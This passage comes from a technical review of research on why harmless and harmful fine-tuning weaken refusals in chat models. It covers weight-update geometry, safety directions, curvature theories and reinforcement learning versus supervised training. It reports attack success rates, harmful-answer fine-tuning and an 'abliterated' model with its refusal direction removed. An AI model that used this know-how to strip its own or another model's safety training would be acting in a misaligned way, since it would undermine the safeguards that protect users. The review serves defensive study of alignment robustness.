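where Pₖ is the projection onto the k directions and ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm. The ratio is 1 if the update lies entirely along those directions and 0 if none of it does. For an unrelated update to a matrix with m rows, it averages k/m.

Suppose a layer has two outputs and the alignment update mainly changes the first. A later update with rows (3, 0) and (0, 4) has a squared norm of 9 + 16 = 25. The projection keeps only the first row, so the ratio of the projected squared norm to the total is 9/25 = 0.36. Unrelated updates would average 0.5, so this one overlaps slightly less with the alignment direction than an unrelated update would on average.

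The second measure, mode subspace overlap, compares two updates with each other. For each update, it takes the strongest output directions that together hold a chosen share of the squared norm. If Q₁ and Q₂ are matrices whose columns are these directions, k₁ and k₂ of them, the overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The numerator is the sum of the squared cosines between every direction in one set and every direction in the other. In a four-dimensional example, the first update uses the directions (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), and the second uses (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0). The squared cosines are 1, 0.36, 0 and 0, so the overlap is 1.36/2 = 0.68.

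The overlap expected by chance is max(k₁, k₂)/d, where d is the number of dimensions. Here that is 0.5, so an overlap of 0.68 is unremarkable. In 4,096 dimensions, chance overlap would be about 0.0005, and 0.68 would be very strong.

### Useful and harmful updates along the same directions

Ponkshe and colleagues fully fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen2.5 chat models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They trained one version of each on 20,000 mathematics questions from MetaMathQA and another on 4,000 harmful answers from BeaverTails. They used GSM8K accuracy to measure usefulness, and had GPT-4o mini rate the harmfulness of answers to harmful requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful).

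For both the mathematical and the harmful update, the energy-kept ratio rose linearly with k and was about the same for the strongest alignment directions as for random ones. This agrees with the earlier LoX calculation, in which an update unrelated to the safety subspace was enough to explain the measurements.

The strongest alignment directions did affect behavior more than random ones. Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of each fine-tuning update that lay along either the strongest quarter of the alignment update's directions or a random quarter, and the table shows the results. The accuracy figures come from the models trained on mathematics, and the harmfulness ratings come from those trained on harmful answers.

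| Model | Measure | No update | Random quarter | Strongest quarter | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 13% | 16% | 21% | 36% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Harmfulness | 2.80 | 3.11 | 3.29 | 4.07 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 47% | 50% | 53% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Harmfulness | 1.55 | 1.66 | 1.80 | 2.09 |
| Llama-2-7B | GSM8K | 20% | 23% | 24% | 30% |
| Llama-2-7B | Harmfulness | 1.74 | 1.91 | 2.34 | 3.41 |

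The strongest directions made the harmful update more harmful and the mathematical update more useful. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are general learning directions, along which almost any change has a large effect.

The balance between the effects on harmfulness and mathematics varies by model. In Llama-2-7B, the strongest quarter produced 36% of the full rise in harmfulness, compared with 10% for a random quarter, and 40% of the gain in mathematics, compared with 30% for a random quarter. The directions therefore look somewhat more relevant to safety than to mathematics in that model. The imbalance is reversed in Llama-3.2-1B.

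In another experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether removing these directions could filter out harm. They trained the models on a mixture of mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the update along the strongest alignment directions. Harmfulness and mathematics accuracy fell together. Removing the alignment directions reduced accuracy faster than removing random directions did, and reduced harmfulness at about the same rate.

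Knowledge scores and refusals of harmless prompts stayed nearly constant in the two Qwen models checked, so neither a general loss of ability nor over-refusal seems to explain these results. The results also held for a Llama-3.2-1B model trained for safety with DPO. No single layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B separated safety from mathematics.

Measuring mode subspace overlap led to a similar conclusion. If safety had its own subspace, the alignment and harmful updates should share it, because one adds refusal behavior and the other removes it. Their overlap was above chance, but it was not the highest of the three pairs in any layer of any model. In the released chat models, the mathematical and harmful updates generally overlapped most.

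This may be partly because the mathematical and harmful runs began from the same chat model and used the same settings, while the alignment update came from the developer's own training. But a shared starting point can't explain why the safety update overlapped most with the mathematical update when Ponkshe and colleagues did the safety training themselves. The mathematical and harmful runs shared a starting point in that experiment too.

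### What a linear test leaves open

Ponkshe and colleagues measured harmfulness only after training that included harmful answers, so they did not test whether training on mathematics alone weakened refusals or which part of that update was responsible. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against filtering harmful updates than against a particular explanation of how harmless data cause forgetting. They also used full fine-tuning, and a LoRA update concentrated in a few directions could behave differently.

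The projections use only the output side of each matrix. A harmful part and a useful part of an update could write along the same output direction but respond to different prompts, and the projection would treat them the same way. A filter that also used the input side might separate them better.

Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the activations produced by mathematics questions and by two sets of harmful prompts. The main subspaces of these activations overlapped, and a harmful set sometimes resembled the mathematics questions more than it resembled the other harmful set. This is compatible with the discovery of refusal directions, because two groups of points can spread along the same main directions and still be easy to separate along a minor one.

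They accept that changing a model's activations along a refusal direction can control its refusals, but they dispute the stronger claim that one stable subspace encodes safety, serves no other purpose and survives fine-tuning. They tested only linear subspaces, so safety could still have a nonlinear structure that their methods would miss.

### Comparing updates with noise and with ordinary training

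A safety update might also be recognizable from the shape of its spectrum. Altaf tested this by comparing fine-tuning updates with random matrices and with updates from data unrelated to alignment.

How low-rank an update looks depends heavily on the measure. Altaf's instruction-tuning update for Qwen2.5-0.5B, described earlier, looks almost random by a simple count, with 97% of full rank compared with 99.6% for random noise. Its effective rank was only 12% below that of noise, but its stable rank was 4.5 times lower. The strongest direction held 4.2% of the update's squared norm, compared with 0.6% for noise.

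This shape isn't specific to alignment. The stable rank, as a share of its maximum, was 0.097 after training on instructions, 0.093 on Wikipedia and 0.094 on code. In the smaller SmolLM2-360M, the type of data affected the shape, but the value for instructions fell between those for Wikipedia and code.

Altaf then trained the instruction-tuned Qwen model with DPO on 10,000 pairs of better and worse answers. A control run used the same pairs but swapped the labels in a random half, which left no overall preference to learn. On held-out pairs, the model trained on the original labels preferred the better answer 65% of the time, and the control did so 51% of the time. The stable ranks were still almost the same (0.053 and 0.055).

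The strongest directions were no more distinctive. Altaf measured the overlap between the top 16 output directions of each pair of updates. The overlap was 0.27 between the proper DPO run and the control, and 0.28 between two proper runs with different seeds. Random subspaces would overlap by 0.02–0.04.

The properly trained model and the control behaved differently, so their updates must differ in some way that affects behavior, but that difference is not visible in the spectral shape or the strongest directions. The test used one small model and fairly weak preference training, and it focused on general answer quality rather than refusals, so it does not rule out that safety training leaves a recognizable pattern.

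These baselines weaken several earlier claims:

- Biderman and colleagues found that the spectrum of a fully fine-tuned matrix looks like the original plus random noise, and saw nothing unusual in it. Measuring the update separately reveals the strong directions that this comparison hid.
- Wu and colleagues argued that post-training is superficial because it hardly changes the effective rank of the weights. Altaf added random noise to the pretrained Qwen3-0.6B, matching the size of its real post-training update. GSM8K accuracy fell from 59.5% to about 4%, while the effective rank changed by only 0.5%. An almost unchanged rank therefore can't show that a change was minor.
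- A concentrated safety update is weaker evidence for a safety subspace than it might seem, because training on Wikipedia also produces one. The LoX experiments are better evidence because they tested how the strongest directions affected refusals.

Altaf also found that the main public version of the OLMo 2 1B pretrained model is not the one its developers fine-tuned, and that its weights have a cosine of 0.00 with those of the fine-tuned model. The difference between these unrelated models still looked like an ordinary fine-tuning update, with a stable rank 4.4 times lower than that of noise. Anyone who computes a safety direction by subtracting two checkpoints should first check that one came from the other.

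Updates unrelated to safety also commonly overlap more than chance would predict. In Altaf's runs, updates from training on different kinds of text had overlaps of 0.12–0.22, at least four times the chance value. A comparison between a fine-tuning update and a safety direction therefore needs a third update, from unrelated data, to show how much overlap is normal.

### Safety corrections for different adapters

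*You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether safety has a fixed place in the weights. If it did, making a medical LoRA adapter safe should require much the same change as making a legal one safe. The paper compared pairs of adapters. One adapter in each pair was trained on data from a professional domain, and the other on the same data plus safety examples. Subtracting the first adapter's update from the second's gives the safety correction for that domain.

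In Qwen2.5-7B, the corrections for eight domains had an average pairwise cosine of 0.028 across 5,488 comparisons of individual matrices, and none exceeded 0.30. By contrast, the updates from a domain adapter and its safety-trained version had an average cosine of 0.207. Arazzi and colleagues conclude that no single fixed direction can make every adapter safe.

The corrections are still slightly related, though. Two random 3,584 × 3,584 matrices, the size of some matrices in this model, typically have a cosine of about 0.0003. If each correction consists of a common part and an unrelated remainder, a cosine of 0.028 implies that the common part has about 17% of the correction's length (√0.028 ≈ 0.17). Safety training also made adapters from different domains slightly more alike, raising the average cosine between their updates from 0.034 to 0.085.

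A weight change can have a large effect on refusals even when its cosine with the true safety correction is small. Arazzi and colleagues trained neural networks to convert unsafe adapters into safe ones. One network, on average, moved adapters about a quarter of the distance to the safety-trained version, and its changes had a cosine of only 0.10 with the true correction. With Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 63.0% to 11.9%, which suggests that many different weight changes can produce refusals.

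Arazzi and colleagues do not report a comparison between corrections trained on the same domain with different random seeds. If those corrections also had a cosine near 0.03, the choice of domain would not explain the low similarity. Their starting models were also pretrained only, so they had no refusals to lose. The corrections show how safety data changes a pretrained model, which may differ from how fine-tuning damages a chat model.

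The corrections seem to be more alike in the model's activations than in its weights. When a network corrected an adapter it had not seen before, the activations on harmful prompts moved 36.7 units along the refusal direction, compared with 6.1 for harmless questions from the adapter's domain. This is compatible with the low cosines between weight changes, because a weight change ΔW affects the activations through ΔWx, and two very different matrices can produce similar shifts for the relevant inputs.

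*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) uses this kind of shared effect. Han and Takahashi extracted a safety direction from the activations of an aligned model, converted it into a rank-1 weight change, and added that change to public models from the same family. Eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored on average 4.9 points below it on safety, and the weight change raised their average score by about 8.5 points. Over-refusal and general ability hardly changed. In the Qwen3-1.7B family, safety also improved, but the other scores worsened more clearly.

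One direction can therefore improve several fine-tuned versions of the same model. But the patched Llama models were on average safer than the instruct model, so the patch probably worked by adding refusals rather than by reversing what each fine-tuning run had done.

### Drift toward danger directions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked the weights throughout harmless fine-tuning with rank-8 LoRA. For each chat model, they first made two danger directions by supervised training on harmful answers, one per dataset, and a safety direction by DPO on safety preferences. Moving the weights along a danger direction made the models less safe, and moving them along the safety direction generally made them safer, though not consistently for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was already very safe.

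At each training step t, Wang and colleagues computed the projection

⟨ΔWₜ, V⟩ / ‖V‖

where ΔWₜ is the change in the weights so far, V is a reference direction, and ⟨ , ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. It measures how far the weights have moved in the direction of V.

When Qwen3-8B was trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, its projection on the danger directions rose from 0 to about 6 while its safety score fell only from 5 to 4. This drift then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. The projection on the safety direction stayed near zero throughout. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat showed the same drift on both Dolly and Alpaca. Both the drift and the loss of safety increased with more training data.

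The steady projection on the safety direction suggests that fine-tuning did not simply reverse the DPO update.

The drift toward danger is harder to interpret. The projection is the update's length multiplied by its cosine with V, so it grows as the update lengthens during training, even if the cosine stays the same. In addition, the danger directions and the harmless fine-tuning updates both came from supervised training on questions and answers, while the safety direction came from DPO. The shared method and format could explain much of the difference.

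A direction learned from other harmless data would be a useful control. If the weights drifted toward it as much as toward the danger directions, the drift would be a general effect of supervised training. Wang and colleagues don't report such a comparison, so their results show that drift and loss of safety occur together, but not that the danger directions explain the loss.

### Choosing examples by their gradients

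Some training examples may push a model toward danger more than others, even if part of the drift is general. Wang and colleagues scored each example by the weight change that one training step on it would cause. The score is that change's normalized projection onto a danger direction minus its projection onto the safety direction, summed over all the matrices.

They then trained separate models on 1,000 examples from each of five risk levels. From the highest risk level to the lowest, the ASR for Qwen3-8B on Dolly was 71.3%, 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6%. The ASR fell at every step in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and danger direction.

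This is good evidence that the directions contain useful information about harmless data, but the method needed some tuning. The scores depend on the weights used to compute them, and Wang and colleagues sometimes switched to a different checkpoint when their first choice did not rank the examples consistently. An ordinary reward model that rated the safety of the training examples also separated the riskiest and safest groups fairly well, with an average ASR gap of 43.8 points, compared with 49.9 for the directions.

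Scores from Llama also ranked examples correctly for Qwen, and Qwen's scores did the same for Llama. Since the two models have entirely different weights, the scores must partly reflect properties of the examples.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether choosing examples in this way could prevent the loss of refusals. They fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two versions of it with additional safety training, each on 100 Alpaca examples. The first selection method chose examples whose gradients were least similar to the gradient from harmful data. The second chose those with the lowest scores under the method of Guan and colleagues, which scores examples by gradient size and answer length. The table gives the ASR after fine-tuning.

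| Starting model | Random examples | Least similar to harmful gradient | Lowest score, Guan's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With about 10,000 safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Choosing the least similar examples reduced the ASR by 9 to 29 points, so the direction of the gradients affects the damage. More than half of the harmful requests still succeeded, even though the two models with additional safety training had started with an ASR of zero. Guo and colleagues conclude that gradient conflict worsens the loss of safety but isn't necessary for it. They propose an explanation based on curvature instead.

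Guan's method provides little information about direction because it doesn't compare gradients with a harmful reference. Short answers also tend to get low scores, and Guan and colleagues had found short answers especially damaging. This may be why the method did worse than random selection for the model with the most safety training.

Wang and colleagues got a much better result with the same Llama model. Its ASR was 0.4% after training on the lowest-risk group of Alpaca examples and 65.8% after training on the highest-risk group. The two teams used different tests and selection methods, but the difference in update strength may matter more. Both used a learning rate of 0.00005, which is high for Guo and colleagues' full fine-tuning and low for Wang and colleagues' LoRA. Careful selection may protect refusals only when the update is weak.

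### Predicting the safety of finished models

The shape and directions of an update might also help to identify unsafe adapters after training. The best evidence is the study by Paul described earlier, in which a score based on adapter spectra and directions predicted harmful compliance fairly well across 24 adapters for one small model. Some of those adapters were trained on reversed preferences, so the score may have detected an unusual training objective rather than damage to safety directions.

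Altaf's results don't contradict this, since swapping half the labels removes the preference, while reversing all of them creates the opposite one. But they suggest that spectral features are unlikely to work without a reference group of similar adapters. Paul's score used such a group, but someone checking an unfamiliar adapter from the internet often won't have one.

Public models also vary more than those in controlled experiments. Han and Takahashi tested seven fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B models, whose safety scores ranged from 14.2 points below the instruct model's to 6.2 points above it and averaged about 3 points below. Their overall average also includes the original pretrained model, which never had safety training and scored 17.5 points below the instruct model.

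One of the seven models was "abliterated", meaning its makers had tried to remove the refusal direction from its weights. It scored 1.9 points below the instruct model, a smaller drop than four of the other six showed. This is a single small model, but the result suggests that deliberately attacking the refusal direction need not reduce a broad safety score more than ordinary fine-tuning does.

### How much of the safety-direction idea survives

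In these comparisons, the directions that matter for refusals also matter for mathematics, and updates from harmless data don't seem to favor them. This gives little support to the idea that safety has its own subspace, which fine-tuning overwrites. Fine-tuning may not overwrite refusals at all. In Guo and colleagues' Llama models, training on 100 harmless examples raised the ASR to between 60% and 86%, but ten safety examples were enough to bring it back to zero. Such a quick recovery would be surprising if fine-tuning had erased everything the models had learned about refusing.

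At a given point in training, some directions in weight space affect refusals much more than others, and examples that push the weights along them tend to do more damage to safety training. But these directions can change as the weights change, and updates along other directions can also add or remove refusals.

A small overlap between a LoRA update and an estimated safety direction is only weak evidence that the update leaves safety training intact. Arazzi and colleagues trained networks that could restore most refusals with weight changes nearly perpendicular to the true correction, and a LoRA adapter may be able to remove refusals with similarly little overlap.

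## Theories of why fine-tuning reaches safety-relevant directions

Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals even though its updates don't seem to favor the weight directions that matter most for safety. Researchers have proposed several theories to explain this. In most of them, the size of the update matters more than its rank. Researchers have barely tested each theory's distinctive predictions on refusals.

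### What a random update would do

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) start from a baseline in which fine-tuning is unrelated to safety. They treat the model's n parameters as a vector θ and suppose that safety depends on a d-dimensional subspace. On average, a fraction d/n of a random update's squared length then lies in that subspace.

For a model with 7 billion parameters and a safety subspace of 100 dimensions, the share is

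100 / 7,000,000,000 ≈ 0.000000014

or one part in 70 million. Near the original weights, the loss of safety grows with the square of the distance moved along the sensitive directions. If those 100 directions are equally sensitive and no others matter, a random update should do 70 million times less damage than an equally long update inside the subspace. A random LoRA update has the same average share at any rank, because it favors no direction either.

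Real fine-tuning does far more damage than the null model predicts. Kim and colleagues also made a model stop refusing by adding random noise to its weights, but this does not contradict the null model, which holds the total length of the update fixed. If noise changes each of the n weights by a typical amount s, the update's squared length is ns². The part inside the d-dimensional safety subspace has squared length ds² however large the model is, so random updates are safe only when they are small.

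### How curvature could bend the path

Springer and colleagues argue that a fine-tuning run can start perpendicular to the safety directions and still drift into them. Their argument has six steps.

1. Define safety loss as the fall in the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal answers on safety prompts. If the original model already answers ideally, this equals the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

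2. The KL divergence is at its minimum at the original weights. As with the pretraining loss, the effect of a small change Δθ therefore depends mostly on curvature:

 safety loss ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

 F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how quickly the model's answers change as the weights move in each direction.

3. Assume that F has a few large eigenvalues, each at least λ, and that the rest are negligible. Moving a distance δ within the sensitive subspace then costs at least ½λδ².

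4. Train by gradient descent with very small steps, and let t be the learning rate times the number of steps. Early in training,

 Δθ ≈ −tg + ½t²Hg

 where g is the initial gradient of the fine-tuning loss and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. Hg describes how the gradient turns as the model moves along it.

5. Assume that g is almost perpendicular to the sensitive subspace, but that Hg has a component of at least κ inside it. The first term then contributes almost nothing there, and the second moves the model a distance of about ½κt².

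6. Put δ = ½κt² into step 3. The safety loss is at least about ⅛λκ²t⁴.

The paper combines the assumptions in steps 3 and 5 into the Alignment Instability Condition. Its three parts are low-rank sensitivity, initial orthogonality and curvature coupling. The paper writes the coupling strength κ as γ, which is unrelated to LoRA's scaling factor.

A model with two weights, x and y, shows how fine-tuning can turn toward a safety-relevant direction. Suppose both weights start at zero, the fine-tuning loss is x + xy, and the safety loss is ½y². At the start, the gradient has no y component, so training only lowers x. Once x is negative, raising y also lowers the fine-tuning loss, so training begins to raise y. At time t = 0.1, y is about 0.005 and the safety loss is 0.0000125; at t = 0.2, they are about 0.02 and 0.0002.

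Doubling the training time quadruples the drift and multiplies the safety loss by 16. If the gradient overlapped with the sensitive direction from the start, doubling the training time would only double the drift and quadruple the loss. The theory therefore predicts that safety declines very slowly at first and then much faster.

### What the fourth power depends on

The result requires an ideal starting model, small steps and early training. An appendix relaxes the first requirement, so that the safety loss only has to be at least as large as the Fisher formula gives, up to a small error. The theory describes plain gradient descent, but most people fine-tune with Adam.

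Most importantly, the coupling κ must be greater than zero. Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety inevitable under their condition but do not prove that harmless tasks meet it. If the sensitive subspace also rotates during training, the coupling must be strong enough to outweigh the rotation.

Even then, the loss follows the fourth power only during part of training. A small initial overlap ε moves the model a distance εt into the subspace. While t is below 2ε/κ, this distance is larger than ½κt², and the loss can grow as t².

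The proof also has a gap. As t approaches zero, its t³ error term shrinks more slowly than the predicted t⁴ effect, so the error could be larger than the effect when training is short. The fourth power is therefore a plausible estimate, but the proof doesn't guarantee it as a minimum.

Springer and colleagues derived this power but did not measure it. They did not track safety during training or estimate κ, which they say would take too much computation. They cite reports of refusals collapsing within a few gradient steps, but overlap from the first step would explain such a rapid collapse at least as well.

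### Harmfulness and overlap in trained models

Their experiments test other parts of the theory. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). The table gives the average ratings for six of the datasets.

| Training data | Qwen, LoRA | Qwen, full | Llama, LoRA | Llama, full |
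|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 GSM8K problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 selected Alpaca examples | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Harmful answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

According to the paper, all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but LoRA left Llama's harmfulness rating essentially unchanged after training on summaries and mathematics. Both methods used the same learning rate, so the LoRA updates may simply have been weaker. Every LoRA run used rank 64, so these results can't show the effect of rank.

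To test for low-rank sensitivity, Springer and colleagues estimated F from gradients on 100 safe answers, after compressing each matrix's gradients to 4,096 numbers. A few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. The small sample weakens this evidence, because if they computed one gradient per answer, the estimate could have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, even if safety depended on thousands of directions. A comparison with gradients from unrelated text would show whether the pattern is specific to safety.

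They then computed an overlap score, ΔθᵀFΔθ, for the compressed update. In full fine-tuning, the score generally separated the harmful datasets from the harmless ones, except for the selected Alpaca examples. The score grows with the square of the update's size, so it may partly measure size rather than direction. For LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that intruder dimensions make the original Fisher matrix a less reliable guide to what an adapter does, but did not test this.

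### Forgetting in a simplified attention model

*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2026) attributes forgetting to the way an update disturbs the tokens as they pass through the layers. Its simplified model repeats one attention head, with the same weights, in every layer. Each token is a point on a sphere, and its movement depends on a weighted average over all the tokens. Under suitable conditions, the tokens cluster around the strongest direction of the value matrix V, which determines what information tokens pass to one another. Forgetting, in this model, means that an update moves the cluster.

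Suppose each of L layers receives an independent random update of size s. One layer moves the tokens by an amount proportional to s/L. Because the updates are independent, their effects partly cancel, and all L layers together move the tokens by about √L × s/L = s/√L. In a deep model, the updates therefore average out when s is much smaller than √L but shift the tokens noticeably when s is about √L. Koubbi and colleagues call this change a phase transition. Identical updates in every layer would not cancel, so in a 64-layer model they could have a similar effect at about one-eighth the size.

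To test this, they added random matrices of ranks 4 to 256 to Qwen3-0.6B and measured its loss on ordinary text. The loss went through a transition as the Frobenius norm of the added matrices increased, and at a given norm it did not depend on rank. This agrees with the null model. With trained adapters, both norm and rank mattered.

Koubbi and colleagues attribute the effect of rank to the directions that trained adapters use. They measured how much V's strongest input direction overlaps with the update's input directions, compared with a random update of the same rank. The overlap was above chance, and at ranks 8 and 32 it increased during training. They describe this as low-rank adapters "locking on" to the dominant direction.

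This measure has two weaknesses. First, it divides by the overlap expected at each rank, so the same actual overlap scores 16 times higher at rank 8 than at rank 128. Second, it doesn't show whether the overlap does harm. An update that strengthens the dominant direction and one that deflects it would both raise the score, although in the paper's theory the first makes the cluster more stable and the second makes it less stable.

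Locking on may be compatible with the finding that LoRA creates intruder dimensions, which are new directions nearly perpendicular to all the old ones. The intruder test examined output directions, whereas the locking-on test examined input directions. An adapter could respond to the input that V already amplifies most and write the result along a new output direction.

Training also moved the disturbance to earlier layers. Koubbi and colleagues recorded the first layer whose activations differed from the original model's by more than 20%. On average, this was about layer 28 (the last layer) at the start of training and about layer 16 at the end. They did not measure safety, so it isn't known whether refusals weaken at the same point as performance on ordinary text.

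### Where reinforcement learning changes the weights

The training method may also influence which directions an update uses. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the model's answer is correct. They propose that reinforcement learning avoids the principal directions, meaning the strongest singular directions of W, for three reasons:

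1. The model learns from its own answers, and each step changes their probabilities only slightly. This limits how far the weights can move.
2. The structure of the pretrained model steers these limited steps away from the principal directions, where small changes would have large effects.
3. The bfloat16 number format rounds away changes smaller than roughly 0.2–0.4% of a weight's value, so many of the remaining changes disappear.

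In public models, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 19% for supervised fine-tuning. It also barely rotated the principal directions, while supervised fine-tuning rotated them much more. Models trained with DPO, the preference method used in several safety experiments, showed the same pattern as reinforcement learning.

Zhu and colleagues also identified principal weights, the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of W. Reinforcement learning changed these less often than expected by chance. Training only the principal half of the weights worked worst, while training about 70% of the weights, mainly non-principal ones, closely matched ordinary reinforcement learning.

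Some of their other evidence is weaker. They rotated some attention matrices without changing the model's function, and found that reinforcement learning then changed different entries. They interpret this as proof that the model's geometry steers the updates, but we would expect the positions to change anyway, because each entry plays a different role after a rotation.

The same paper also tested PiSSA, the LoRA variant that starts from the strongest singular directions, in reinforcement learning at ranks 8, 32 and 64. PiSSA was no better than ordinary LoRA and often collapsed at higher learning rates. PiSSA may just have needed a lower rate, as it does in supervised training.

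### On-policy distillation as a further test

On-policy distillation combines features of both methods. A student model writes its own answers, as in reinforcement learning, but a stronger teacher model guides every token, which gives much more detailed feedback. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the three methods on Qwen3-8B.

| | Supervised | On-policy distillation | Reinforcement learning |
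|---|---|---|---|
| Weights unchanged | 8.1% | 51.6% | 77.2% |
| Rotation in a sample layer | above 10° | about 1° | below 0.5° |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Training steps | about 5,400 | about 300 | about 1,000 |

On-policy distillation fell between the other two methods, as Zhu and colleagues' theory would suggest. But supervised training used a peak learning rate ten times higher, ran for many more steps and started from a different model. Comparing on-policy distillation with the remaining method is more informative, since those two shared a starting model and learning rate.

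Shen and colleagues also restricted later updates to 16 input directions taken from the update about a fifth of the way through training. Distillation continued almost as well as before, while supervised training got worse. A low-rank adapter might therefore be enough for on-policy distillation. The update's stable rank hardly changed when the answers did not come from the current student, so learning from its own answers probably doesn't explain the stable rank.

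In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) tested that explanation under better-matched conditions. They distilled Llama-3.1-8B teachers into Llama-3.2-1B students with full fine-tuning, and separately varied the learning rate and whether the student or the teacher wrote the answers. At a learning rate of 0.00001, average accuracy on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points, and 85–90% of the weights were unchanged. At 0.00005, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, and only 52–60% of the weights were unchanged. Who wrote the answers made little difference to either result.

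The size of the update may explain much of the apparent difference between training methods. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) reports one comparison in which the supervised update, relative to the original weights, was 17 times as large as the one from on-policy distillation. A small update also can't rotate well-separated singular directions very far, whichever method produces it.

The share of weights that training changes also depends on the optimizer. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B changed about 10% of the weights with AdamW and 0.01% with plain gradient descent. The number of changed weights is therefore a poor measure of which directions matter.

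### Safety after reinforcement learning

The Zhu, Shen and Piskorz studies did not test refusals. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested them in Qwen2.5 models trained on mathematics or code. On average, the rate of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning.

The average for reinforcement learning includes models that had only been pretrained and had no trained refusals to lose, so the results for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct are more relevant. On the largest test set, that model gave harmful answers to 9.9% of requests before further training and 15.7% after reinforcement learning. Two models produced from it by supervised training gave harmful answers to 27.5% and 50.3%. On three of the four smaller test sets, reinforcement learning left the rate the same or slightly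 lower, and on the fourth it raised the rate from 10% to 12%. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to weaken refusals less than supervised training does, but still to weaken them somewhat. Cho and colleagues did not match the training data or update sizes, so something other than the training method could explain the difference.

In one theory, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty scales the probability of each type of answer in proportion to exp(g/β), where g is its chance of earning the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If safe and unsafe answers are equally likely to earn the reward, their relative probabilities stay the same. But the theory treats each prompt separately. In a real model, all prompts share the same weights, so training on mathematics can still change how the model answers harmful requests.

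Reinforcement learning can also damage safety when the reward favors unsafe shortcuts. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026), supervised training taught a model to ask enough questions before handling a request for a medication refill. Reinforcement learning then raised its total reward, but the average number of questions fell from 2.8 to 1.3 or 1.6, depending on the method. The score on high-risk cases fell from 0.195 to about 0.04, below the untrained model's 0.151. Avoiding principal directions would not prevent this, because the reward favored asking fewer questions.

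The available evidence about on-policy distillation concerns how well newly installed safety lasts. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) distilled safety from one 1.7-billion-parameter model into another, then fine-tuned the student on GSM8K. When the teacher wrote the answers used for distillation, the student's safety could hold up even worse than after ordinary safety training. The paper favors on-policy distillation, in which the student writes those answers.

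### What the theories predict

The theories make different predictions about the settings that users control.

| Theory | Rank | Learning rate | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random update | No average effect at a fixed update size | Matters only through update size | Matters only through update size |
| Curvature | No direct effect | Doubling it multiplies early safety loss by 16 | Same as learning rate |
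| Simplified attention | No effect for random updates, but trained low-rank adapters may target dominant directions | Little forgetting until the update is large enough | Disturbance reaches earlier layers |
| Off-principal updates | Low rank is often enough for reinforcement learning | High rates can force changes along principal directions | No clear prediction for safety |

None of these theories explains the recovery that Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw, where harmfulness rose during the first pass or two through the training data and then fell. The curvature theory covers only early training, so the recovery doesn't contradict it.

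One experiment could distinguish between several of these theories. Researchers would train adapters of different ranks on harmless data with plain gradient descent, saving the model often during the first few hundred steps. For each saved model, they would measure how much the probability of the original model's refusals had fallen. Attack success rate would be a less suitable measure because it can jump suddenly when a small change in probabilities switches many answers from refusal to compliance.

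They could then compare training for twice as long with doubling the strength of a saved update without changing its direction. For small updates, doubling the strength should multiply the safety loss by about four. If doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16, the path has probably bent toward sensitive directions, as Springer and colleagues predict. If both multiply it by four, a constant overlap with those directions from the start is enough to explain the damage.

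Replacing each trained update with a random one of the same rank and size would test the null model. If safety fell sharply at about the same update size regardless of learning rate and duration, that would favor a threshold like the one Koubbi and colleagues describe. Comparing reinforcement learning with supervised training at equal update sizes would show whether avoiding principal directions protects refusals or whether smaller updates are enough to protect them.

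## Adapters constrained by estimated safety directions

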